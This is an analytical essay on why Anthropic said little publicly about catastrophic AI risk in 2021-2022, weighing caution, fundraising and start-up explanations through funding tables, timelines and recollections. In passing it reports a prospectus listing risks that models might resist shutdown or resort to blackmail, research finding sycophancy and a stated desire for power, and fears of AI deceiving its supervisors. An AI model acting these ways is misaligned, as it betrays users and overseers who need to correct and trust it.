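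The best reply is that people don't believe a warning without evidence, and may not listen to the next one. GPT-2 was still hurting Amodei's credibility somewhat four years later, when Patel brought it up to ask whether people like him worried too much. Anthropic acknowledged the problem when it wrote that nearly everyone who claims to be working on one of the biggest developments in history has been wrong, "often laughably so". In 2021 it was a start-up with a few dozen staff at most and no product. If it had announced that its field might end civilisation, many people would have dismissed this as grandiose advertising. Karnofsky also wrote in Cold Takes that people with only a vague idea of the danger may decide too quickly that it has passed.

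Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony is an example of the kind of warning the founders evidently preferred. Anthropic had spent about six months with experts on biological attacks, going through every step an attacker would need to complete. Some of the necessary information was easy to find online, but some was scattered across textbooks or had never been written down, such as how to tell why a laboratory procedure has failed. Amodei told Patel that models mostly couldn't supply this harder-to-find information, but sometimes could, and had been getting better at it. He inferred that they might enable large-scale attacks within two or three years.

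Amodei's 2023 warning to Congress was much more persuasive than a general statement of alarm would have been, but it wasn't proof. He was extrapolating from a trend, and he told Patel that the chance might be only 50-50. Some people misunderstood the warning and thought he was worried about facts that anyone could look up. So he was willing to speak on incomplete evidence and accept that some of his audience would get it wrong. It is fair to ask why he and his colleagues had to be so much more careful a year earlier.

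The reply is a good argument against loud, confident warnings, but Anthropic could have given a quiet, uncertain one. UC Berkeley's 2021 letter to the standards agency simply listed global catastrophes among other risks. Anthropic's own researchers wrote in a December 2021 paper that future systems might have "truly devastating results", so the company could have repeated that to the White House without making a new claim.

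How much the delay mattered depends on how long people have to prepare. In 2023 Anthropic thought AI might have an impact comparable to the industrial revolution within about a decade. If the founders already thought so in 2021, and the public needed that decade to get ready, two years of silence used up about a fifth of it. In August 2023 Amodei told Patel that a model might hold an hour's conversation like a generally well-educated person within two or three years. Two years was a long time to wait on that schedule, though he didn't think such a model would necessarily be dangerous.

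## The case that the quiet served fundraising

Caution doesn't explain very well why Anthropic's funding announcements were so mild. Fundraising is an obvious alternative explanation, since a funding announcement is partly a message to future investors. The suspicion is that talk of catastrophe would have put off ordinary investors and customers, so the founders kept it for private conversations with people who shared their fears.

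### Where the money came from

Anthropic raised money twice in these two years, and named its main investors each time.

| Round | Amount | Lead investor | Other named investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $124 million | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, Eric Schmidt |
| April 2022 | $580 million | Sam Bankman-Fried, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX | Caroline Ellison, Jim McClave, Nishad Singh, Jaan Tallinn, the Center for Emerging Risk Research |

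Anthropic did not publish how much each investor paid, but Perrigo reported that Bankman-Fried invested $500 million through FTX. The two rounds total $704 million, so FTX supplied about 71 per cent of the money, assuming its whole investment went into these rounds. Most of it must have gone into the 2022 round, since the 2021 round raised only $124 million and Tallinn led it. If all of it did, FTX provided 86 per cent of the 2022 round and everyone else provided $80 million. Two of the other investors were close to Bankman-Fried. Ellison helped run his trading firm, Alameda Research, and Nishad Singh was an FTX executive.

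Much of the remaining money came from people who had worried about AI for years. Tallinn, Anthropic's lead investor, had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit to which the Amodeis gave their frankest interview of the period. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was the main funder of Open Philanthropy, which gave large grants for AI safety. The clearest exception was Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who invested tens of millions of dollars in 2021, according to The New Indian Express. Even if he invested nearly $100 million, he supplied only about a seventh of the two-year total.

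FTX collapsed in November 2022, nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, as the journalist Rajiv Singh noted in *Anthropic* (2026), a magazine history of the company. Bankman-Fried, who had supplied most of Anthropic's funds, later went to prison for fraud. There is no sign that Anthropic had to return the money, but it could expect no more from him. His stake passed to FTX's bankruptcy estate, which had to sell it to repay customers. The shares carried no votes, so neither Bankman-Fried nor the estate could have used them to control the company.

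The New Indian Express gives the sale price as $884 million. That probably covers only part of the stake, because Perrigo wrote that the estate sold most of it in March 2024 and kept the rest. Even so, FTX's customers got back much more from that sale than Bankman-Fried had paid for the whole stake.

### How mild language could have helped

A sceptic's argument can rest on the funders Anthropic would need later, even if Tallinn and Bankman-Fried didn't mind warnings about AI. The founders had studied scaling laws and knew that each generation of models would cost much more than the last. By 2024 Amodei was predicting that training a frontier model would cost around $1 billion, and the trend pointed to about $10 billion for the next generation. A few rich sympathisers could not pay such bills for long. Anthropic would eventually need money from venture capital firms, large technology companies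 and paying customers, who could still find anything its founders had said publicly in 2021.

Words like "reliable" and "steerable" were useful for fundraising because an investor who wanted a profit could read them as product features. In private, the founders could tell an investor more worried about AI risk how they planned to avoid a race. Neither investor would necessarily have heard anything false, but the two might have formed quite different ideas of the company they were funding.

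In a 2025 message about seeking investment from Gulf states, Amodei wrote that the prospect of further funding could give investors some soft power and make their wishes harder to resist. He proposed seeing how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to conditions, then refusing if investors asked for them. He was writing about foreign governments, three years after the quiet period, so the message is not an admission about 2021. But he evidently understood that an investor can influence a company before asking for anything.

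*Understanding Anthropic* (Hobart, 2026) gives some idea of how the early company looked to people in finance. Hobart, who writes a newsletter about business and technology, recalled that he took a while to see Anthropic as a serious business. He had thought of OpenAI as mostly concerned with "not ending the world", and Anthropic, which had broken away from it, seemed even more cautious and less commercial. A start-up that might be seen this way has a good reason to play down its fears. Hobart's account also suggests that playing them down didn't work very well, since he had a fair idea of Anthropic's character anyway. He is only one reader, though, and better informed than most.

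Anthropic's 2026 share prospectus shows how the company now writes for ordinary investors. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that nearly a third of the prospectus's 335 pages are about risks, including the possibility that models might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail. The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, also names Dario Amodei's reputation as a risk. That would have been an odd concern in 2021, when he had little public reputation.

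But thezvi, a blogger who read the filing closely, wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it still played down the danger "quite a lot". He found only brief mentions of existential risk, all in the passive voice, and an effort to sound as much like a normal company as possible. On the cover, Anthropic mentions its commitment to AI "safety and responsibility" and refers readers to page 26 for the risks.

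If thezvi is right, Anthropic softens its language for investors even in a document that is legally supposed to warn them. That would make it easier to believe that it did the same in 2021, when no law required it to mention risk. But I would not put much weight on this, because lawyers review every sentence of a prospectus and prospectus covers rarely discuss disaster.

Investors weren't frightened. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. A start-up with no product perhaps can't risk alarming people the way a company with more than $16 billion of revenue in half a year can.

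The prospectus is less helpful on what early investors heard. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the filing shows a net loss in every year since 2021, so Anthropic depended on investors' money throughout the quiet period. But press accounts of the filing don't mention any description of the founders' early pitches. No investor presentation or court record from those years is publicly known that would settle the matter, so the remaining evidence is people's memories of private conversations.

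### What people remember hearing

The most detailed account comes from Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who has written about language models for years. Gwern talked with Amodei at some length in late October 2022 and came away believing that Anthropic had a policy for avoiding an arms race. It would spend heavily on scaling and build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but release only its second-best models to the public. If a rival released something better, Anthropic could then catch up, so it would stay relevant without being the one to raise the standard.

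When Amodei and Gwern spoke, Anthropic had a finished Claude that it was not releasing, and ChatGPT was a month away. On this account, Amodei was therefore describing what the company was doing at the time. Gwern also thought the first two public versions of Claude fitted the policy, since Claude 2 was clearly weaker than GPT-4. But Gwern didn't publish any of this until 2024, and reported an impression of a policy without quoting any promise from Amodei.

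Other people's accounts are harder to use, mainly because they are undated or reached the public through someone else.

| Whose account | What they understood | When they heard it | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gwern | Anthropic would release only second-best models | Late October 2022 | First-hand, written in 2024 |
| Dustin Moskovitz, who invested in 2021 | Anthropic had committed not to advance the frontier meaningfully with a launch | Unknown | His own statement, later taken down, which others had quoted |
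| Nishad Singh, who invested in 2022 | Much the same as Moskovitz | Unknown | Second-hand, from a critic of Anthropic in 2025 |
| An unnamed Anthropic employee | Talk of this kind was widespread in 2022 | 2022 | Second-hand, and another employee disputed what it meant |

Moskovitz matters most here because he was an early investor. If Amodei gave him this assurance before he invested, it may have helped persuade him, but it isn't clear when they talked. In 2024 someone asked whether it was before or after September 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules about the safeguards it would need before training or releasing more capable models. Without an answer, we can't tell whether Moskovitz's impression had anything to do with the 2021 round.

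The claim about Nishad Singh is weaker, because the critic who made it gave no quotation and believed nobody had reported it before. The critic also wrote that Anthropic's leaders had made this promise to many people, including prospective employees and philanthropic investors, and that some of them now felt Amodei had gone back on it. That may be true, but most of those people are anonymous.

### The dispute after Claude 3

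Hardly anyone discussed these conversations in public until March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3. Perrigo noted that it was, by some measures, the most capable publicly available AI system. The release looked like a broken promise to anyone who thought Anthropic had promised to stay behind.

Anthropic employees who joined the argument mostly denied there had been a promise. One remembered the earlier strategy as much vaguer, which was to think carefully about when to release models and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety. Another, who had joined in 2023 after years in the AI safety community, had barely heard of the supposed pledge before Claude 3 came out. When a critic raised Moskovitz's belief with several employees at a social event, some said staying behind the frontier might have been a priority a couple of years earlier but had never been an explicit commitment.

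These replies deny that Anthropic bound itself, but they leave open that Amodei told people in 2022 what he then intended to do. An employee who arrived in 2023 also can't know what he said to an investor two years before. Gwern, however, wrote after seeing Moskovitz's account, which could have coloured his memory of a conversation nearly eighteen months old. Most likely, Amodei described a real intention to avoid leading the market, and some listeners took it as a promise. He may or may not have encouraged them to. One critic's list of possibilities included listeners reading too much into his remarks, poor communication, a change of mind, and deliberate vagueness or lying. No public evidence rules out any of them.

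Some of Anthropic's defenders said that Claude 3 hadn't advanced the frontier much anyway. It did well on GPQA, a test of very hard science questions, but on most other tests it was only slightly better than GPT-4, and worse than one newer version of GPT-4. Whether that counts as a meaningful advance depends on what Amodei said, and nobody had a written record of it.

*Anthropic AI made the right call*, a forum post from the time, has a more interesting defence, based on how investors behave. Investors would be eager to fund OpenAI if it alone had the best version of a world-changing technology, because it could charge high prices in a huge market. If several companies had comparable models, investors would expect competition to keep prices down, and they would divide their money because they wouldn't know which company would win. By catching up with OpenAI, Anthropic might therefore have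 made it harder for OpenAI to raise money.

This could be right if investors had a fixed sum to spend on AI. But a strong second company can also persuade them to spend more in total, which is roughly what Amodei feared in 2022. And even if the release was wise, that doesn't help someone who invested on the understanding that there would be no such release.

One commenter objected that Anthropic had achieved this supposed benefit by deceiving people. The commenter pointed to a paraphrase of an investor's account, in which Amodei hoped for a lead that competitors could never close. If he said that to some investors while telling Moskovitz that he would avoid any meaningful lead, one of the statements looked like a lie. Someone else replied that both could be true, because a company can be far ahead in private without releasing its best model. That is logically correct and fits Gwern's account,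 but it would still mean that investors who wanted restraint and investors who wanted dominance could both find the same plan appealing. This is probably the best evidence for the fundraising explanation, though it depends on an undated paraphrase.

Others had little sympathy for anyone who felt betrayed. One wrote that no company with hundreds of staff and billions of dollars in commercial investment would keep such a commitment for long. He or she suggested that people who had believed it should ask what else they believed only because they wanted to. This may be a fair prediction, but it doesn't excuse a company that encourages people to believe in the commitment.

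The complaints grew broader in 2025. One long post discussed the supposed promise alongside Anthropic's lobbying and changes to its safety rules, and called on the company to say publicly whether its frontier policy had changed. Its author thought the leadership habitually reassured people and then moved on. Another post, which its author said was not a balanced analysis, argued that Amodei and his colleagues had been speeding up AI since their time at OpenAI. By the time of the share offering, some prominent people in AI safety had openly broken with Anthropic. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center".

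### How far the private assurances explain the quiet

All of the accounts are about which models Anthropic would release. None describes Amodei speaking more frankly about catastrophe to an investor than he did on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. He may well have done so, but investors like Tallinn hardly needed to hear it. The accounts therefore bear on Anthropic's quiet about capabilities but do little to explain its quiet about risk.

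Amodei had already described something like this plan publicly, on that podcast in March 2022. There he talked about restraint in what Anthropic built. From what he heard that October, Gwern understood Amodei to mean restraint only in what the company released, with the best models kept inside it. Gwern's version is more ambitious, and a funder who feared AI might have found it less reassuring than the public one.

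Amodei had also held a similar view before Anthropic had any investors. In her book on OpenAI, Karen Hao describes a debate there after GPT-2, when staff worried that larger language models would be more dangerous. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale its models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, because he thought a lead would give it time to make them safe. That is close to what Gwern reported more than three years later, so Amodei probably didn't invent the idea to please Anthropic's funders, though he could have believed in it and still noticed that they liked it.

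The fundraising explanation is stronger on why Anthropic never wrote the plan down. Anyone could have held the company to a published rule, while an unwritten one reassured the people who heard it and left Anthropic free to drop it if a later investor or a stronger rival made it hard to keep. That freedom was valuable if the founders were thinking about future investors. But the employees' account, that there was no settled rule to publish, is at least as plausible for a company with a few dozen people.

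### Investors who didn't need mild language

Most of Anthropic's early money came from people who already took AI risk seriously and would not have been shocked to read about catastrophe in a funding announcement. This is a problem for the idea that Anthropic kept quiet to please its investors.

In a later online discussion, Tallinn disagreed with a suggestion that Anthropic would have had a harder time starting up without him and Moskovitz. He was sure that the founders could have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps at a better valuation, but his impression was that they didn't want venture capitalists' desire for profit to play a big part in the early strategy. He thought that having like-minded investors might have helped with recruiting, though he wasn't certain.

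Tallinn led the 2021 round, so he was in a good position to know, although he was still guessing at other people's motives and at offers that nobody had made. If he was right, the founders passed over the kind of investor whom mild language would have reassured, and it would be strange for them to have chosen their words to suit those investors. They might have been preparing for later rounds, as the sceptic suggests, but that is a more distant motive, and no document or recollection from 2021 or 2022 supports it.

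Anthropic didn't need mild language to attract recruits either. According to Nolan, most of the early employees came from the AI safety community, and a blunt public warning might have attracted more people from that community.

The early funders might not have rewarded a higher public profile on AI risk. Some people who feared AI also worried that publicity would speed it up, and a funder who thought that way could have preferred a company that stayed quiet. In that case the quiet would have suited fundraising because investors were worried about AI, which is nearly the opposite of the usual reason. It would then be hard to tell the caution and fundraising explanations apart.

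The decision not to release Claude in the summer of 2022 is evidence against a fundraising motive, though weaker than it first seems. Anthropic gave up publicity and probably a lot of money, but it had announced $580 million of new funding in April 2022 and didn't need a spectacular demonstration to pay its bills. Holding Claude back sacrificed future wealth more than it risked the company's survival. The choice would have been harder in December, after FTX had collapsed and ChatGPT had become popular.

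The next year is a better test. With Bankman-Fried no longer a possible funder, Anthropic turned to conventional investors, beginning with Google. Spark Capital led a $450 million round in May 2023, and Amazon committed up to $4 billion in September, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*. If the founders had kept quiet about catastrophe to avoid frightening such investors, they had the most reason to do so that year. Instead, Anthropic published a long statement about catastrophic risk in March, and Amodei warned the Senate about large-scale destruction in July, two months before Amazon made its commitment.

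ChatGPT had changed investors' minds by then, and many of them would probably have put up with almost any opinion from a company that could build a rival to it. The founders couldn't have counted on that in 2021, so they may have wrongly believed that warnings would cost them money. But if fundraising explained the quiet, Anthropic should have become more guarded as it came to depend on ordinary investors, and it became more outspoken.

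Money probably mattered in a less calculating way. When Anthropic announced the 2022 round, it had around 40 employees and had raised about $17.6 million for each of them. Most of that was for computing, but a start-up with that much money can go a long time without customers or press coverage. A company living on ordinary venture capital would have been under pressure to show growth, and the easiest way to do that in 2022 was to release a chatbot, but Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried aren't known to have asked Anthropic for one.

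## The case that the quiet was ordinary for a young company

Anthropic's low profile may need no special explanation. Small start-ups with nothing to sell often attract little notice, whatever their founders believe about AI.

Anthropic also began during the pandemic. Daniela Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that the founders met to talk in early 2021 in someone's backyard, in masks and six feet apart, because most people couldn't get a vaccine yet. But this helps explain only the first few months of quiet, and even then the staff could have written blog posts from home. By March 2022 they had an office in San Francisco and ate lunch together every day.

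### How many people worked there

Anthropic was small throughout the period and grew much faster afterwards. The 2022 figures below come from Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's second funding announcement and Perrigo. The 2023 figures come from The Information, a technology news site.

| Date | Approximate staff |
|---|---|
| First months of 2021 | 15 to 20 |
| March 2022 | 35 |
| April 2022 | 40 |
| Summer 2022 | 50 |
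| Start of 2023 | 85 |
| Late 2023 | 300 |
| 2024 | 500 |

Axios' *Scoop* (2025) put Anthropic's communications and brand team at about 80 people in November 2025. That is nearly as many as the whole company employed at the start of 2023. The communications team had only about 20 people in May 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic to rapidly expand communications team* (2025).

Anthropic's first communications hire was Sasha de Marigny. Axios doesn't say when she joined, so it isn't clear whether Anthropic employed anyone to deal with the press in 2021 or 2022. When Daniela Amodei described the company's vacancies in March 2022, she mentioned engineers, policy experts, operations staff and several other roles, but no press officer. She did say she couldn't list everything. By November 2023 the company had a head of corporate and policy communications, if The Org's directory entry *Sally Aldous*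 is right.

Anthropic had policy staff much sooner. Jack Clark was already policy director in June 2021, when AI Business listed the early employees. By March 2022, Anthropic had 1.5 people on policy and another 1.5 studying the effects of AI on society. One person apparently split their time between the two teams, which would make three people in all, nearly a tenth of the staff.

Then Anthropic hired Michael Sellitto, a former director for cybersecurity policy at the US National Security Council. He started in June 2022, according to The Org's *Michael Sellitto*. That August the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave him a part-time fellowship and introduced him as Anthropic's Head of Geopolitics and Security Policy. CNAS (2022) wrote that his job was to examine how AI affects national competitiveness and international security.

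Anthropic had about 50 people and no product, yet it was paying someone to think about geopolitics, so it evidently had time for policymakers, at least. Its small size explains fairly well why it gave so few interviews, but it is a poor explanation for what Clark left out of his Senate testimony that September, because by then Anthropic had at least two senior people whose work was to talk to governments about AI.

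### What publicity would have been for

Start-ups usually want publicity because they need customers, money or staff. Anthropic wasn't looking for customers, and in May 2021 it said its new money would pay for research and for "building prototypes". Most of its early investors already worried about AI and didn't need press coverage to learn about the company.

The company did need staff. Daniela Amodei said in a March 2022 podcast interview that it was hiring a lot and was badly short of engineers, because experiments on AI systems need so much custom software. The Future of Life Institute listed career opportunities among the interview's subjects, and she told listeners more than once to look at the jobs page. The founders' one long interview of the period was therefore partly a job advertisement. A specialist podcast was probably better for recruiting than a newspaper, since its listeners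 already cared about AI safety. That is enough to explain why the Amodeis chose it, without assuming they wanted to avoid hype.

Publicity also takes time. For his 2024 profile, Perrigo spent three days at Anthropic's headquarters and interviewed Amodei and nine senior employees. Ten people would have been about a fifth of the company in the summer of 2022. A research group short of engineers might understandably decline that kind of attention, or never seek it.

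This argument is much weaker as an explanation for the quiet about risk. Anthropic's staff were already writing funding announcements, letters to the White House and testimony, so they had time to write a sentence about catastrophe, even if they might have debated the wording.

### OpenAI and DeepMind at the same age

OpenAI and DeepMind are useful comparisons because both began as research laboratories that hoped to build artificial general intelligence, and some of their founders feared it. DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014.

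| | Anthropic | OpenAI | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Started** | Early 2021 | December 2015 | 2010 |
| **Time to first product** | About two years (Claude, March 2023) | About four and a half years (paid access to its models, June 2020) | No known product before the sale to Google |
| **Publicity at launch** | Some coverage, after about four months of silence | National press on the same day | Very little |
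| **Early research** | Regular papers from late 2021 | A promise to share work openly | A system that learned Atari games, 2013 |
| **Early public statement on catastrophic risk** | Founders' podcast interview; brief passages in papers | A sentence in the launch announcement about damage to society | One founder's interview with a specialist forum, 2011 |

It was normal for a laboratory of this kind to have no product after two years. OpenAI took more than twice as long as Anthropic to sell anything. DeepMind did develop a product, a fashion website called KITSEE that used machine vision for search and recommendations, but apparently abandoned it around the time of DeepMind's sale to Google. Business Insider found almost no trace of the site online and concluded that it may never have gone live.

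DeepMind had more reason than Anthropic to try shopping websites. The article *DeepMind and Google* reports that DeepMind raised £2 million early on, £1.4 million of it from the investor Peter Thiel. Anthropic's first round was far larger, so it could put off deciding what to sell.

Cohere, another young AI company, was already selling businesses access to its large language models in 2021. The Information reported that the Canadian start-up had 150 employees in January 2023, when Anthropic had about 85. A small company could sell a language model in those years if that was its purpose, so Anthropic's youth alone didn't prevent it from having a product.

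Anthropic's decision to hold back a finished chatbot in 2022 is harder to call ordinary. OpenAI kept GPT-4 private for several months around the same time, but it was selling other models in the meantime. Anthropic had no product to sell, so it gave up much more by waiting.

The papers fit the ordinary explanation better, because a company trying to hide wouldn't publish steadily. A laboratory full of former academics would, and might not think of doing much else to make itself known. DeepMind was also young in 2013, when it built the Atari system that it names among its biggest breakthroughs. Research was the most interesting thing that either company could show the public at that age.

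OpenAI's launch was very different from the other two. *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* (Higginbotham, 2015), published in Fortune on the day of the launch, described several technology giants joining to invest $1 billion. An early version of OpenAI's "About" page, from when it had 60 researchers and engineers, has a section for the press. OpenAI was then only slightly larger than Anthropic was in the summer of 2022, so a small laboratory can have a high public profile. But Elon Musk was one of OpenAI's founders, and very few start-ups can count on that much attention. Anthropic's four months of silence and modest funding announcement look more typical.

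### What the other founders said about danger

OpenAI mentioned the danger of AI on its first day, writing that human-level AI could bring enormous benefits and that "it's equally hard to imagine how much it could damage society" if people built or used it incorrectly (quoted in The Next Web, *OpenAI is a $1 billion nonprofit dedicated to artificial intelligence research*). In the copy of the announcement that Conn (2015) posted on the Future of Life Institute's website as *OpenAI Announced*, OpenAI also hoped to see AI distributed as widely "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's own site (OpenAI, 2015) omits "safely".

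This was a mild warning. OpenAI didn't explain how the damage might happen, and it balanced the warning with an equally vague hope. Nonprofit Quarterly (2015) reported the launch alongside a more frightening remark Musk had made earlier, that AI might be the "biggest existential threat to mankind". Still, OpenAI attracted plenty of money and favourable attention despite including a sentence about serious harm in its launch announcement. Anthropic could have written something similar in 2021.

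DeepMind looks more like Anthropic. In 2011 its co-founder Shane Legg told an interviewer for LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, that he ranked AI first among the risks of the century. The Amodeis said nothing that strong in their 2022 interview. But Legg was one founder answering questions for people who already took the subject seriously, and newspaper readers were unlikely to come across the interview.

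Two laboratories are too few to establish what is normal, and the proper comparison is arguably with AI companies in general. Most of those selling software in 2021 didn't talk about catastrophe, and few people found this odd. By that standard, Anthropic's quiet about risk was ordinary, and its papers made it unusually frank.

Most of the companies in the wider comparison presumably weren't expecting a catastrophe. The silence of a company that has never thought about human extinction needs no explanation. Anthropic's founders had thought about it for years, so their silence can't have had the same cause, and it makes more sense to compare them with founders who shared the worry. One of those two laboratories raised it at launch, and a founder of the other raised it where few people would see. Anthropic's behaviour falls within that range, towards the quieter end.

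### How many people were listening

A company can also seem quiet because nobody is paying attention. Perrigo wrote that ChatGPT set off "a frenzy of hype and investment". Before that, a general reporter had little reason to profile the head of a 40-person laboratory with no product, but afterward almost anyone who ran an AI company could get an interview. Some of the difference between Anthropic's press coverage in 2022 and in 2023 would therefore have appeared even if the founders had behaved the same in both years.

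Still, there was some interest in AI before ChatGPT, and editors were clearly willing to run a dramatic story about a language model. The press covered OpenAI's launch in 2015, and GPT-2 made headlines in 2019. In June 2022, news outlets around the world reported a Google engineer's claim that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient.

These examples wouldn't necessarily have encouraged Anthropic to speak. Many researchers had accused OpenAI of hype over GPT-2, and most experts rejected the engineer's claim about LaMDA. A founder could reasonably have concluded that the press covered AI mainly when someone said something startling, and that it would either ignore a careful account of an uncertain danger or make it sound like science fiction.

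Low interest in AI also meant that hardly anyone asked Anthropic about catastrophe. The White House and the Senate committee had other subjects in mind. When someone did ask, as Lucas Perry of the Future of Life Institute did, Dario Amodei answered openly. A good part of the quiet about risk may therefore have come from the ordinary habit of answering the questions people ask. This is probably the best argument for the plain explanation, because it requires no plan to conceal anything and fits nearly everything Anthropic said outside its papers.

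It doesn't fit the two funding announcements, where nobody had set Anthropic a question and it could choose its own subject.

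## Why the company began to speak in 2023

On 8 March 2023, without being asked, Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety*, a long essay about how AI might lead to catastrophe. By the end of July, Dario and Daniela Amodei had both signed a statement about the risk of human extinction from AI, and Dario Amodei had warned the Senate that AI could help people carry out large biological attacks.

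Each explanation for Anthropic's low profile implies a different reason for ending it, so the change in 2023 is a chance to test them. If the founders were afraid of starting a race, they could talk more freely once a rival had started one and public models had caught up with theirs. If they were trying not to alarm investors, they would have changed their tone when they needed different investors, or customers. If the company was quiet because it was young and had nothing to sell, it would have started talking when it had a product.

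Unfortunately for the test, all of this happened in about four months.

| Date | Event | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November 2022 | FTX collapses | Money |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Rival |
| Late 2022 | Google invests in Anthropic; a closed test of Claude begins | Money, product |
| 3 February 2023 | Google and Anthropic announce a partnership | Money, product |
| 8 March 2023 | Anthropic publishes its essay; news breaks of another funding round | Warning, money |
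| 14 March 2023 | Anthropic launches Claude | Product |
| 23 May 2023 | Anthropic announces $450 million of funding | Money |
| 30 May 2023 | The Amodeis sign the statement on extinction | Warning |
| 25 July 2023 | Dario Amodei testifies to the Senate | Warning |
| August 2023 | Patel publishes his long interview with Amodei | Publicity |

The dates alone can't show whether money or caution better explains why Anthropic began to speak, because FTX collapsed 19 days before ChatGPT came out. Money would look like a poor explanation if FTX had survived and Anthropic had still started talking that spring, and caution would look like a poor one if ChatGPT had flopped and Anthropic had launched Claude anyway to replace FTX's support. Claude launched six days after the essay, but Anthropic had obviously been planning the launch for longer than that. The order of some smaller events and the wording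 of what Anthropic published are more useful than these dates.

### Google's money and the first customers

Google Cloud (2023) announced on 3 February that Anthropic had chosen it as its preferred cloud provider and that it planned to build large clusters of chips for Anthropic. Google had also bought a stake in the company. Mollman (2023) reported in Fortune that it paid $300 million for roughly 10 per cent, while Axios (2023) put the price at $400 million. The higher figure fits Axios's total of $1.1 billion raised by early March, since Anthropic's two earlier rounds came to $704 million.

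Google had reportedly made the investment in late 2022, on condition that Anthropic spend the money on Google's computers. Press reports give no exact date. Google may have decided before ChatGPT became famous, or even before FTX failed, and in either case Anthropic lacked a rich backer only briefly, if at all.

In Anthropic's announcement, Amodei said the partnership would support "the next phase of Anthropic", in which the company would deploy its systems to more people. He didn't mention any danger in doing so. Google Cloud wrote that Anthropic had already begun deploying its technology publicly in 2023, but Claude was still in a closed beta more than a month later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Generative AI startup Anthropic raises another $300M, bringing its value to $4.1B* (2023).

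That beta began late in 2022, according to a TechCrunch story that Slashdot quoted. An Anthropic spokesperson told TechCrunch in March that the company had been investing for several months in the infrastructure it needed to serve customers. It is unclear whether this work started before ChatGPT came out on 30 November. If Anthropic was already preparing to sell Claude by then, Amodei's later account, in which the company waited for someone else to start the race, would need some revision.

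The dates show that Anthropic became more open about capabilities before it became more open about risk. It was arranging to sell Claude for at least a month, and probably longer, before it explained its fears to the public. If only the fear of a race had kept it from talking about catastrophe, it could have published its essay in early December, when the race had plainly begun, but it took another three months. Perhaps the essay took that long to write, since many people have to agree on an essay that speaks for a whole company.

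### What was new in the essay

Anyone who had read the papers or heard the Amodeis' interview with the Future of Life Institute already knew most of the ideas. But Anthropic had now made the full argument for how larger models could lead to disaster in its own name, where customers and reporters would find it.

Anthropic's argument started with computing power. Training the largest models still cost far less than building the Hubble Space Telescope, so developers could afford to spend much more. Anthropic guessed that the computing power used to train the largest models would grow about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. By comparison, GPT-3 used about 250 times as much as GPT-2. Many of the staff felt that a thousandfold increase could bring AI to human level on most tasks. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that publicly available facts supported a chance of more than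 10 per cent that broadly human-level AI would arrive within a decade. In the main text it went further, saying that its overall picture of rapid progress was more likely right than wrong.

Anthropic then gave two reasons to worry. People may be unable to supervise an AI that is far better than they are at its work, just as a chess novice can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves. If such a system had goals that conflicted with people's, the consequences "could be dire". Rapid progress could also disrupt jobs, economies and the balance of power between countries, which could make it harder for developers to be careful.

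How bad things get would depend on how hard AI is to make safe, and Anthropic said it didn't know. It described three possibilities:

- In the optimistic case, existing methods such as RLHF are already largely enough, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption.
- In the intermediate case, catastrophe is possible, but a big scientific effort can prevent it.
- In the pessimistic case, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, and so developers "must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems".

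If the last case turned out to be true, Anthropic wanted its research to help build a strong argument for halting development across the industry. It had said nothing like this in its earlier announcements or its letters to the White House. It made this statement publicly a week before launching its first product, but it added that it didn't think the systems then available were an imminent concern.

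Anthropic had some new evidence. It mentioned that models had recently shown sycophancy and "a stated desire for power", both of which its researchers had reported in December. But it also wrote that the most frightening problems might appear only in systems clever enough to deceive people, which nobody had built. Even in 2024, Amodei told Perrigo that he couldn't yet go to government officials and declare "a clear and present danger", because it wouldn't be credible. Anthropic therefore began to discuss catastrophe in public while it was still waiting for proof, so waiting for proof is a weaker excuse for its earlier silence.

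Anthropic's stated reason was that "as more people have become aware of AI progress, it feels timely" to give its views and explain its strategy. This sounds most like the ordinary explanation, in which a company explains itself once people are interested. The reason also fits a cautious company, because a warning adds little excitement when people are already excited. Anthropic mentioned the smaller gap between Claude and public models, but as a reason for deploying Claude, not for writing the essay. It didn't discuss its investors.

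### How people received it

On a forum about AI risk, one reader called Anthropic's worldview cogent and thought it very good that the staff were publishing their beliefs. The same reader was frightened that OpenAI and Anthropic, both supposedly concerned with safety, were speeding up AI by racing each other.

Some readers were relieved to see the essay. Before it came out, the commenter who had found Anthropic less forthcoming than OpenAI and DeepMind had asked which dangers worried it most, whether it would stop competing and help if another careful developer came close to artificial general intelligence, and what it would do with such a system itself. Someone later replied with a link to the essay. In it, Anthropic answered the question about dangers fairly well but did not explain what it would do if it or a rival succeeded. People in the field were clearly pressing for an explanation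 before March, and that may be part of why Anthropic published one.

Another reader asked how likely each of the three cases was. An Anthropic employee declined to give an official figure, but wrote that staff views averaged out to roughly equal odds because nobody had much evidence either way. The employee added that anyone who put the pessimistic case at about 33 per cent should find that "absolutely terrifying". The essay gives no such number. As it had since 2021, the company was telling readers of a specialist forum something starker than it told everyone else.

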